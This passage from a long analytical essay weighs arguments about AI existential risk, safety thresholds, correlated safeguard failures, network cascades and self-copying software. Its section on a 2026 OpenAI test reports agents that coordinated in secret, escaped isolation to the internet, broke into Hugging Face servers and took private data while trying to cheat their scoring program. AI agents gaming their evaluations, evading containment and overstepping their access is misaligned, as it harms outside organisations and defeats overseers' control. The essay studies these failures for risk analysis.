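7. Where extinction is possible, anything less than a guarantee is not safe enough.

The forecast that AI will keep improving and start to modify itself is plausible, but it depends on what people choose to build. Yampolskiy himself suggests relying on narrow AI systems, each easier to control than a general one, and he would consider moratoriums and partial bans. If those measures worked, the forecast would be wrong.

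Extinction by definition allows no second chance, but most failures fall far short of it. Fridman, the interviewer, said there was a big leap from getting a model to do something unintended to killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that present systems do limited damage only because their abilities are limited, and that a system able to affect all of humanity would do damage on that scale. He may be right, but smaller failures could still come first and teach people something, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Those lessons wouldn't help against a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction.

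The demand for zero bugs is too strong. Airliners fly with bugs in their software, because a bug brings down an aircraft only if the other safeguards also fail. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will all fail one time in a million. This calculation is less reassuring when the danger comes from something intelligent because, as Yampolskiy points out, a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a single trick defeats all three safeguards, the chance of failure is back to 1 in 100. Bugs are therefore more dangerous in a capable AI than in an aircraft, but it doesn't follow that every bug would be fatal.

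Yampolskiy's premises about the record of complex software and the limits of checking it are better supported, in part by undecidability results in computer science. They show that nobody can give an absolute guarantee of safety. But the comparison with perpetual motion misleadingly suggests a stronger conclusion. Perpetual motion would violate the laws of thermodynamics, whereas no known law of nature prevents a hazard rate from falling. Keeping AI safe would take continual work, as keeping airliners safe does.

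The last step of the argument, from "not guaranteed" to "not safe enough", fails as a general rule. A technology whose total risk stayed below 2% for ever would be neither 100% safe nor certain to end in disaster. Many people would still refuse a 2% chance of extinction, but that is a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Yampolskiy doesn't apply the rule consistently. His paper ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is "a lot better than doing nothing", but there would be no reason to make the effort if safety short of 100% were worth nothing.

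In the interview, Yampolskiy goes well beyond claiming that some risk will remain. Fridman introduces him as someone who puts the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 99.99% or more. Almost everyone would find a risk that high unacceptable, but impossibility proofs can't establish it, because they show only that the risk is above zero. Yampolskiy also needs the premise that the hazard rate will stay high or rise. He says defenders can keep up for a while, but the gap in ability between people and machines eventually becomes too large.

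*Designing for perpetual control* quotes another version of the argument, also from 2024, in which Yampolskiy describes a device that would always guarantee that "the new iteration is just as safe". That would not be enough. If each version of a system were exactly as safe as the last, the hazard rate would stay constant, and any constant rate above zero eventually leads to catastrophe. Each version would have to be safer than the one before. A commenter on the post observes that humanity also keeps learning and changing without any guarantee, so the argument would apply to humanity too. This means that keeping AI out of the world wouldn't give people the guarantee Yampolskiy asks for, but it doesn't refute his argument, since humanity may also be heading for disaster.

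Koçak and colleagues compared his argument with that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, such as personal AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages like spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry quickly, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. If he is right, people will develop a defence against each new danger, and the hazard rate could stay low. Since the two men disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, evidence could in principle change their minds, though much of it may not be available until the systems exist.

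### Whether the dangerous period will end

Ord thinks humanity is in unusual danger now but could reach safety later. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his 2020 book of the same name, he notes that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanoes had a 1% chance of wiping people out each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 per century, it would be about 14%. Ord concludes that natural risk must be lower than about 1 in 1,000 per century.

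Nuclear weapons changed this in the twentieth century, and Ord believes the danger has grown since then. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about one in six. If that risk recurred every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. He therefore wants humanity to get out of immediate danger and then build lasting safeguards. *What is existential security?* quotes his aim of making it "almost impossible to fail". After that, humanity could take its time deciding what to do with its future.

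The idea that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries is known as the time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks how much depends on it. He begins with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

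value of the future = v × (1 − r) / r

This model assumes that the risk of extinction, r, is the same in every century. The future is then worth only four times as much as one century if r is 20%, and almost a thousand times as much if r is 0.1%. Cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century's value, whatever r is.

Thorstad then assumes that the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and falls afterward. The table uses his figures for the benefit, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

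| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Benefit if later risk is 1% per century | Benefit if later risk is 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | about 1 in 70,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A long future therefore requires that the dangerous period be short and that the risk after it be very low. Thorstad doubts there are good grounds to expect this. Those who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. He considers several reasons why the risk might fall anyway.

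Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail and tests it on particular virtues, such as unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others under one government, that government would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That would be an improvement, but Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a factor much larger than twenty.

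The argument he takes most seriously comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a model of economic growth and existential risk in 2020. In the model, risk increases with consumption and decreases with the output of a safety sector:

risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

Here C is the amount people consume, H is the amount of safety they produce, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose if they die. They should therefore put more of their labour and research into safety. Under some assumptions, this drives the risk towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

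Thorstad objects that dangers such as misaligned AI and engineered diseases come mainly from advances in technology, and much less from consumption. In the model, better technology raises the output of both sectors, so a version in which technology causes the danger might behave quite differently. Safety research can also be dangerous. A machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord himself thinks such research would be a bad idea for this reason. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but real countries spend too little because each bears only part of the danger and would prefer others to pay.

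Another suggestion is to settle other planets, which would protect people from asteroids. But Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and a small colony on Mars would be unlikely to escape a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period by enabling a single authority to manage all the other risks. For that to work, AI would have to do what its operators intend. The people or institutions in control of the most powerful systems would also have to keep them away from anyone who wanted to do harm, have good aims of their own, be stable enough to survive coups and slow decline, and be able to recover from whatever disasters still happened. If each of these five conditions independently had a 99% chance of holding through any given century, the chance of all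 five holding would be 95% for one century and only about 60% for ten.

The conditions also conflict. When fewer people control powerful AI, it is easier to keep it from criminals, but more depends on the character of the people who control it. Technical safety research can't resolve this conflict, since a perfectly obedient AI would obey a dictator as readily as anyone else.

Part of the difficulty would exist without AI, because any technology that makes irreversible destruction easier raises the same questions about who may use it and who will stop everyone else from using it. A solution for AI might therefore only postpone the next danger, but the delay would still be useful because institutions could improve in the meantime.

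### Ruin as a reason for precaution

If nobody can promise that the hazard rate will fall, one response is to refuse the risk altogether. The probability writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and several co-authors take this view in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). They argue that where an action might cause global ruin, its supporters should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

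They argue that someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin as a one-off, and survives, has just as much reason to take it again. After about 7,000 such chances, the probability of ruin passes 50%, and it keeps rising towards 100% as more are taken. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

They also argue that the harm is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They therefore reject the usual comparison of costs and benefits, the method behind ALARP, for risks of this kind.

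The principle applies only to harm that can spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues exempt small amounts of nuclear power, since even a bad accident would stay local, but apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants. They don't discuss AI, but a technology that can copy itself across worldwide networks would seem to fall under the principle too.

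Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is a reason for more care, because an unreliable model makes extreme outcomes more likely. People who distrust the models often conclude instead that there is less reason to act. The same argument would apply to people who dismiss warnings about AI on the grounds that nobody can predict what it will do.

Every alternative also carries some chance of ruin. Building advanced AI might lead to extinction, but so might going without it, if it would have helped to stop an engineered plague. A rule that forbids any action with a chance of infinite harm would forbid both. Taleb and colleagues answer a simpler form of this objection, that by their logic nobody should cross the street, by pointing out that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else. This answers the street example, but it doesn't help a government when both of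 its options could end in extinction.

The government could instead choose the option with the lower probability of ruin. This rule is sensible, but it requires officials to estimate and compare probabilities, which treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make unnecessary. It also lets them choose an option with some risk.

Taleb and colleagues don't consistently treat the harm as infinite either. They accept that people can treat some risks as practically zero, and they aren't greatly worried by, for example, a probability of ruin that rises from 10^−40 to 10^−30. If the harm were infinite, even 10^−40 would be too much. They have in effect set an extremely strict acceptance threshold for ruin. Their disagreement with HSE is then about where the threshold should be and who has to prove what, though British operators already have to make the case that their operations are safe.

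The harm may be finite, because humanity's expected future is finite as long as it faces other dangers. In Thorstad's simple model, a background risk of 0.1% per century makes the future worth about a thousand centuries. Losing that would be enormously harmful, but people could still weigh the harm against a small probability.

The argument from repetition is better, because people do talk themselves into one exception after another. They can avoid this by keeping track of how much risk they have already taken. A government could set a limit on total risk for all time, such as 1%, and count each new exposure against it, much as aviation engineers divide one limit among a hundred kinds of failure. Once the limit was reached, the government would refuse any further risk, however small it looked by itself.

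Other critics think that talk of extinction distorts the debate. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to pace its progress. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* replies mainly that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability, yet almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against extinction. It argues that experts should first investigate whether the outcome could happen, as physicists did in 1942 when they calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

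Policy can't respond to every imaginable story in which a harmless activity kills everyone. Taleb and colleagues offer a partial test, which is whether a harm could spread through the whole system. The test helps filter out dangers that are clearly local, but it shows only how large a disaster could be, not how likely it is. For example, a virus and a rumour can both spread worldwide, but they are not equally likely to cause extinction.

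The demand for strong evidence also applies to people who say AI is safe. They make an extraordinary claim too if they say that a new and poorly understood technology has a yearly extinction risk below one in a million. A critic may be right that nobody has shown the risk to be high and still have no basis for saying it is low.

### The value of waiting

Caution can be justified without treating the harm as infinite. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area. People who preserve a valley this year can still build on it next year, but they can't undo the loss once they build. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, because it lets them use what they learn. Economists call this benefit option value,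 and it exists even for people who aren't averse to risk.

Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 10 in each of the next two decades if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case building it causes a permanent loss of 150. Building it now has an expected value of:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3

This is positive, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours building. But suppose that ten years of research would show for certain whether the technology is dangerous. By waiting, people lose the first decade's benefit but avoid the loss completely, because they build only if the technology is safe:

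0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is worth three times as much as building now. If people would learn nothing from the research, waiting would be worth no more than zero, because they would face the same gamble ten years later with only one decade of benefits left to gain. The argument therefore supports a delay only if people are likely to learn something during it. This is uncertain for AI, because researchers can study some dangers in existing systems, but others may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet.

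Arrow and Fisher also assumed that waiting keeps both options open. This may not hold for AI, because waiting could be partly irreversible too. If a government holds back its own developers, a rival may build the technology in the meantime and leave that government with no influence over how it is built.

Delay also leads to deaths if the technology would have saved lives. Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of argument for genetically modified crops, comparing it to telling poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say that hunger comes mostly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that people who lack vitamin A could get it from ordinary fortified food. Their reply works where a safer alternative exists, but it is weaker for a disease that nobody knows how to cure without AI.

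The number of lives lost by delaying advanced AI can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, equal to 0.075% of the eight billion people now alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. Someone who also counted future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

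Natural disasters add almost nothing to the risk of delaying advanced AI. On Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, ten more years of exposure would carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are more serious reasons to hurry, but only if AI would make them less likely. A delay could also backfire if only the most careful developers observed it, because the others would be the first to build the most dangerous systems.

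## Connected systems and failures that spread

How far the hazard rate can fall also depends on the connections between systems. Companies build products on each other's models, AI agents exchange messages and run code on shared machines, and all of them need electricity and the internet. The case against declaring AI risk controlled partly assumes that a local failure can spread through these connections. If so, the systems together could be dangerous even when each one is safe enough on its own. Research on reactors, banks and power grids partly supports this, but it also shows that connections can contain failures.

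### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow built the best-known version of the argument on the Three Mile Island accident. The reactor lost its normal supply of cooling water, and the backup supply didn't work because somebody had left its valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, while a control-room light made it look shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The plant had a defence against each of these failures, but nobody had planned for all of them happening within a few minutes.

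Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. One was interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't intend and the operators can't see at the time. The other was tight coupling, where each event quickly causes the next, leaving little time for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can usually wait a week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that such systems will have some accidents, which he called normal accidents, however careful their operators are.

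An inevitable accident can still be rare. Perrow compared it to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. A system could have a normal accident once every million years and remain below an acceptance threshold. Showing that its risk is above the threshold therefore also requires an estimate of how often accidents happen, which the theory doesn't provide. Not every normal accident becomes a disaster either, as Three Mile Island showed.

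Adding safeguards doesn't always help. Perrow argued that precautions make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. In 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. It blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations run complex and tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a moving deck, and many of the crew are about twenty years old. Even the most junior sailor on deck can call off a landing, several people watch each operation, and officers praise sailors who report their own mistakes.

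A good safety record can also be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered a wrongly wired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, which sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

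AI companies could adopt many of the carriers' habits, such as letting junior staff stop a test. Matching the carriers' experience would be harder, because a deck crew repeats the same operation thousands of times and can see at once when it goes wrong, while an AI company's staff work with a new model every few months.

### When safeguards fail together

If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail together only once in a million times, provided their failures are independent. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and any one of them was enough to fly the aircraft. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the pipes of all three systems, which ran close together in the tail. The crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

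Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it is to suppose that a share b of each safeguard's failures comes from something that disables all the safeguards at once. If there are n safeguards and each fails with probability q, then:

chance that all fail = b × q + ((1 − b) × q)^n

The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and the second is the chance that every safeguard happens to fail separately. The table gives the results when each safeguard fails 1% of the time.

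| Share of failures with a common cause | Three safeguards all fail | Four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose a regulator allows a total failure at most once in 100,000 times. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time easily meet that limit if their failures are independent, because all three would fail together only once in a million times. But if 1% of each safeguard's failures have a cause common to all three, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, which is ten times the limit. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one fails 1% of the time in both cases.

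Safeguards for AI can easily share a weakness. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to watch the first, and use a third to search the records afterwards. If all three learned from similar data, an unusual request that fools one may fool the others. The developer could reduce this risk by using different kinds of safeguard, such as a monitoring model, a physical limit on network access and a person who has to approve certain actions. It would still have to estimate what share of failures would affect several safeguards at once, and nobody has long accident records for AI like those reactor engineers use to make this estimate.

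### Small shocks and large ones

Connections between banks can spread losses, but they can also divide them into smaller shares. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that lend to each other and finds that the safest arrangement depends on the size of the shock.

In a simplified example, ten banks each hold 10 to cover losses. A bank that loses more than 10 fails, and the rest of its loss falls on the banks that lent to it. If all ten have lent equally to each other and one loses 95, the remaining 85 is split among the other nine, which lose about 9.4 each and survive. If instead the banks form a ring, each borrowing from only one other, the 85 falls on a single bank, which fails and passes on 75 to the next, and so on around the ring.

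| Arrangement of ten banks | Failures after a loss of 95 | Failures after a loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank linked to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 9 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

In the fully linked network, only the first bank fails if the loss is 100 or less, but all ten fail if it is even slightly larger. When the banks are split into separate groups, more of them fail under the smaller loss, but half survive the larger one because the failed banks' depositors bear the rest of the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model, and they quote Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who called such networks "robust-yet-fragile".

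This makes a good safety record harder to interpret. A regulator who saw the fully linked banks survive a hundred small losses would reasonably think them the safest of the three, but would have learned little about the effect of a large loss. A network of AI systems might likewise correct thousands of small errors a day and still be vulnerable to an error that reached every system at once.

Networks can also depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks with random links, in which every node needs a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too, which cuts off more nodes in the second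 network, and then more in the first.

A single random network keeps a working core as long as its nodes average more than one link each. Two interdependent random networks need an average of about 2.45 links per node. If nodes start with an average of four links, a single network holds together until about 75% of its nodes have failed, but the pair collapses at about 39%. The pair also collapses abruptly, with about 31% of its nodes still working just before that point and practically none just after it, whereas a single network's working core shrinks gradually to nothing.

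Real power grids behave differently, because their operators can use the communication network to stop a failure. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested this with a model of the Polish grid that simulated the flow of electricity. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes had a link to the communication network. More links made collapse more likely in a model like Buldyrev and colleagues', but they made the grid safer in two of the three more realistic models, because operators could see overloaded lines and reduce demand before the lines failed.

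The exception was a design in which parts of the grid shut down as soon as they lost communication. Korkali and colleagues regard this as bad engineering that current standards try to avoid, for example by giving communication equipment its own batteries. Their results refute the claim that more connection always means more risk. But the experiments used random failures, so they don't show what would happen with an intelligent attacker, which could look for the weakest points and target the control links themselves.

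Engineers can also limit how far a failure travels. Perrow (1999) suggested in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* that complex systems be divided into units joined by monitored links, although this makes the systems less efficient. After the Iowa crash, the manufacturer of the DC-10 added a valve to keep fluid in part of the hydraulics if a pipe in the tail broke. American stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading for 15 minutes when prices fall by 7% in a day.

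Circuit breakers need careful design too. China introduced one for its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, because investors had rushed to sell before trading could be halted.

Separation is possible for AI, but an agent that can't install software, read a web page or get help from another program can do little work. Developers therefore leave some links open and rely on them to carry only what they are meant to carry.

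### Isolated agents that worked together

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some safeguards it uses in its products. It gave the agents separate tasks and intended them to have no contact with each other or the internet.

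The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied it, partly to keep them from connecting to the internet directly. The agents used this service to leave each other messages, and later to get onto the internet. The precaution had created new risks, much as Perrow warned that precautions can.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program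 worked. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

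Assessing these agents one at a time would have underestimated the risk they posed as a group. Suppose tests of single agents had shown that 1 in 100 would attack an outside company. If the agents acted independently, about five out of 533 would attack. When the attack actually began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Their decisions were plainly tied to one another. They were not a random sample, though, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board.

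This happened for at least two reasons: the agents read each other's messages, and they had things in common that would have pushed them the same way without any contact. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents that drove the attack were also copies of one model, with the same habits from training. The figures don't show how much each reason contributed.

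When one agent's failure can spread to others, a safeguard also reduces the group's risk by less than it reduces each agent's. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to tamper with systems outside its task. Suppose that without them 1 agent in 1,000 would find a way out and share it, and with them only 1 in 100,000 would. Among 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so would fall from almost 100% to about 10%, which is only a tenfold reduction. With a million agents, the chance would be almost 100% even with the safeguards.

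### An ordinary fault or a new kind

Some people read the incident as a series of ordinary mistakes. OpenAI staff had noticed messages between agents in late May. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over the software service. It shut the service down and repaired it, then restarted the tests two days later, before the people in charge of the response understood what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, takes a similar view.

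On this reading, the remedies are old ones, such as giving each program only the access it needs, dividing up the network and acting on alarms. OpenAI agrees that these basics matter as much as ever. It also says that its current system for monitoring its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the claim concerns an incident the company had already studied in detail, and the alarm in June shows that people can receive a warning and carry on. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm or refute the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

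Perrow's definition supports the first reading. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and failures still combine in an unexpected way. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he thinks people could have prevented. An incident that followed two months of missed warnings looks more like those two. If so, it is weak evidence that connected AI systems must have accidents, but good evidence that they have them when people are careless.

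Others think better security won't be enough. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger controls. OpenAI traces part of the cause to training, in which its models had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe their surroundings. The repairs in early July closed some routes, but the agents found others within days. In September, when the company was already strengthening its controls, a configuration error let another model onto the internet. Engineers know how to correct such errors, but in a large company that changes its systems every day, they will keep making new ones.

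Both readings can be true, because unusual agents exploited ordinary weaknesses. If two valves in a reactor each stick 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are stuck at once only one time in 10,000. A capable agent searches for faults and combines them, so it may only need two faults to exist somewhere in the network at the same time. In a network with hundreds of parts that each have a 1% chance of a fault, two such faults almost always exist. This is the best reason to think that interconnection is more dangerous with AI than with pumps and valves.

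This is a reason to distrust one kind of estimate, but it doesn't put the risk above every possible threshold. Developers can reduce the number of faults, run their own searches for combinations of faults, and shut down a group of agents at the first sign of contact. But a developer that counts isolation among its safeguards should test it repeatedly, with many agents running at once.

### Harms that build up

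A failure can also spread slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes that AI could cause. In the decisive kind, which most writers on the subject have in mind, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a shock that people would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

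In her example, set in 2040, several problems combine to destroy civilisation, though no single AI system could have done so. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made people doubt most of what they read. Automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and they drift into war.

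If the effects of separate AI products can add up to a disaster, checking models one at a time will miss the danger. Suppose a country's hospitals, shops and banks could manage without power for ten days. Eight companies then sell AI products that each shorten this by a day, perhaps by replacing staff who knew how to work on paper. None of the products can hack a power station or design a weapon, so each passes every test for dangerous capabilities. But the country can now manage for only two days, so an ordinary three-day power cut would be a disaster.

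Kasirzadeh therefore wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI. An acceptance threshold for accumulative risk would have to apply to the condition of society as well as to individual models. It could require, for example, that hospitals can work for a certain number of days without their computers.

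She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. The pandemic is an awkward example for her because it also showed how much societies can recover from. It killed millions of people and closed much of the world economy, but power, food supplies and government kept working in most places, and scientists who shared data across borders developed vaccines within a year.

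The hypothesis depends on damage building up faster than people repair it, and people do make repairs. Banks held more capital after 2008, and companies improve their security after a break-in. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects the overall trend to be downward. She offers a thought experiment rather than measurements, and doesn't say where the critical point lies or how anyone would recognise it in advance. The step from a terrible decade to a permanent collapse is the least supported part of her argument. Her narrower point, that harmless-looking products can together make society fragile, doesn't depend on that step.

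Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the fact that some failures will get through. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should focus more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, than on keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. A model that writes an email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely mainly on email filters and browsers, which still work when the criminal uses a different model. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

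This is a good answer to the claim that prevention has to be perfect. A ship's owner can buy lifeboats without predicting what might sink the ship. It is weaker for the worst outcomes, since nobody recovers from extinction. Here Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their view that a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI is too speculative to guide policy. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely would still put prevention first.

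Backups and defences also have to keep working during the failures they are meant for. A backup service in the same data centre as the original goes down with it, and an AI system that defends a network may have the same weakness as the one attacking it. Paper records, manual controls and staff who practise using them don't have this problem, but they cost money every year and seem useless until something goes wrong. A company under pressure to cut costs is likely to drop them first, especially once its AI systems have worked well for a few years.

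## Self-copying software and the point at which spread dies out

A program that copies itself can keep spreading for as long as it finds new machines to run on, and each copy can make more copies. The damage from a failed bank or power line, by contrast, travels only along links that already exist. The case against declaring AI risk controlled therefore has a separate step about copies that nobody can recall.

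Epidemiologists never find every person with measles, but an outbreak still dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Software that copies itself dies out under the same condition, even if some copies are never found.

### The reproduction number

The outcome depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it. If R is 0.9, one escaped copy makes 0.9 copies on average, those make 0.81 between them, and so on:

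1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If each copy makes an average of 0.9 new copies (R = 0.9), one escape leads to about ten copies in all, including the first. If R is 1.1, each generation is 10% larger than the last, and starting from one copy, the 50th new generation has about 117. Growth stops only when the copies run short of machines or defenders push R back down to 1 or below.

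Even when R is above 1, many escapes die out, because somebody may remove the first copy before it makes another. If copying and removal both happen at steady rates, the chance that an escape dies out is 1/R, which is about 91% when R is 1.1. The chance that ten separate escapes all die out is only 39%. So a company whose first escaped agent soon disappeared would have learned little about whether R was above 1.

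R also doesn't measure how fast the software spreads. When R is 1.1, the number of copies doubles about every seven generations, which takes about seven hours if a generation lasts an hour and about seven months if it lasts a month.

Defenders can lower R by removing copies sooner or by protecting machines. If R would be 3 with every machine open to attack, protecting a random two-thirds of them brings it down to 1. In general, bringing R down to 1 requires protecting a share of 1 − 1/R. Keeping R below 1 is a good answer to the worry that nobody can find every copy, because a hidden copy that can't replace itself will eventually stop mattering.

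An R below 1 doesn't make the risk acceptable. If careless users and criminals started 1,000 outbreaks a year at an R of 0.9, about 10,000 copies would run each year, and some of them might do serious damage. When R is this close to 1, even a small increase adds many copies. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the number.

### Networks with a few very busy machines

This reasoning treats all machines alike. On real networks a few machines have far more connections than the rest, which lowers the critical point.

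Researchers often study this with the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, in which each computer is either healthy or infected and can catch the same infection again after its owner cleans it. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate at which the infection passes along one link divided by the rate at which owners clean infected computers. If every computer has k links, an infected one passes the infection to about λk others before its owner cleans it. R is then λk, and the critical spreading rate is 1/k. If each computer has four links, the critical rate is 0.25.

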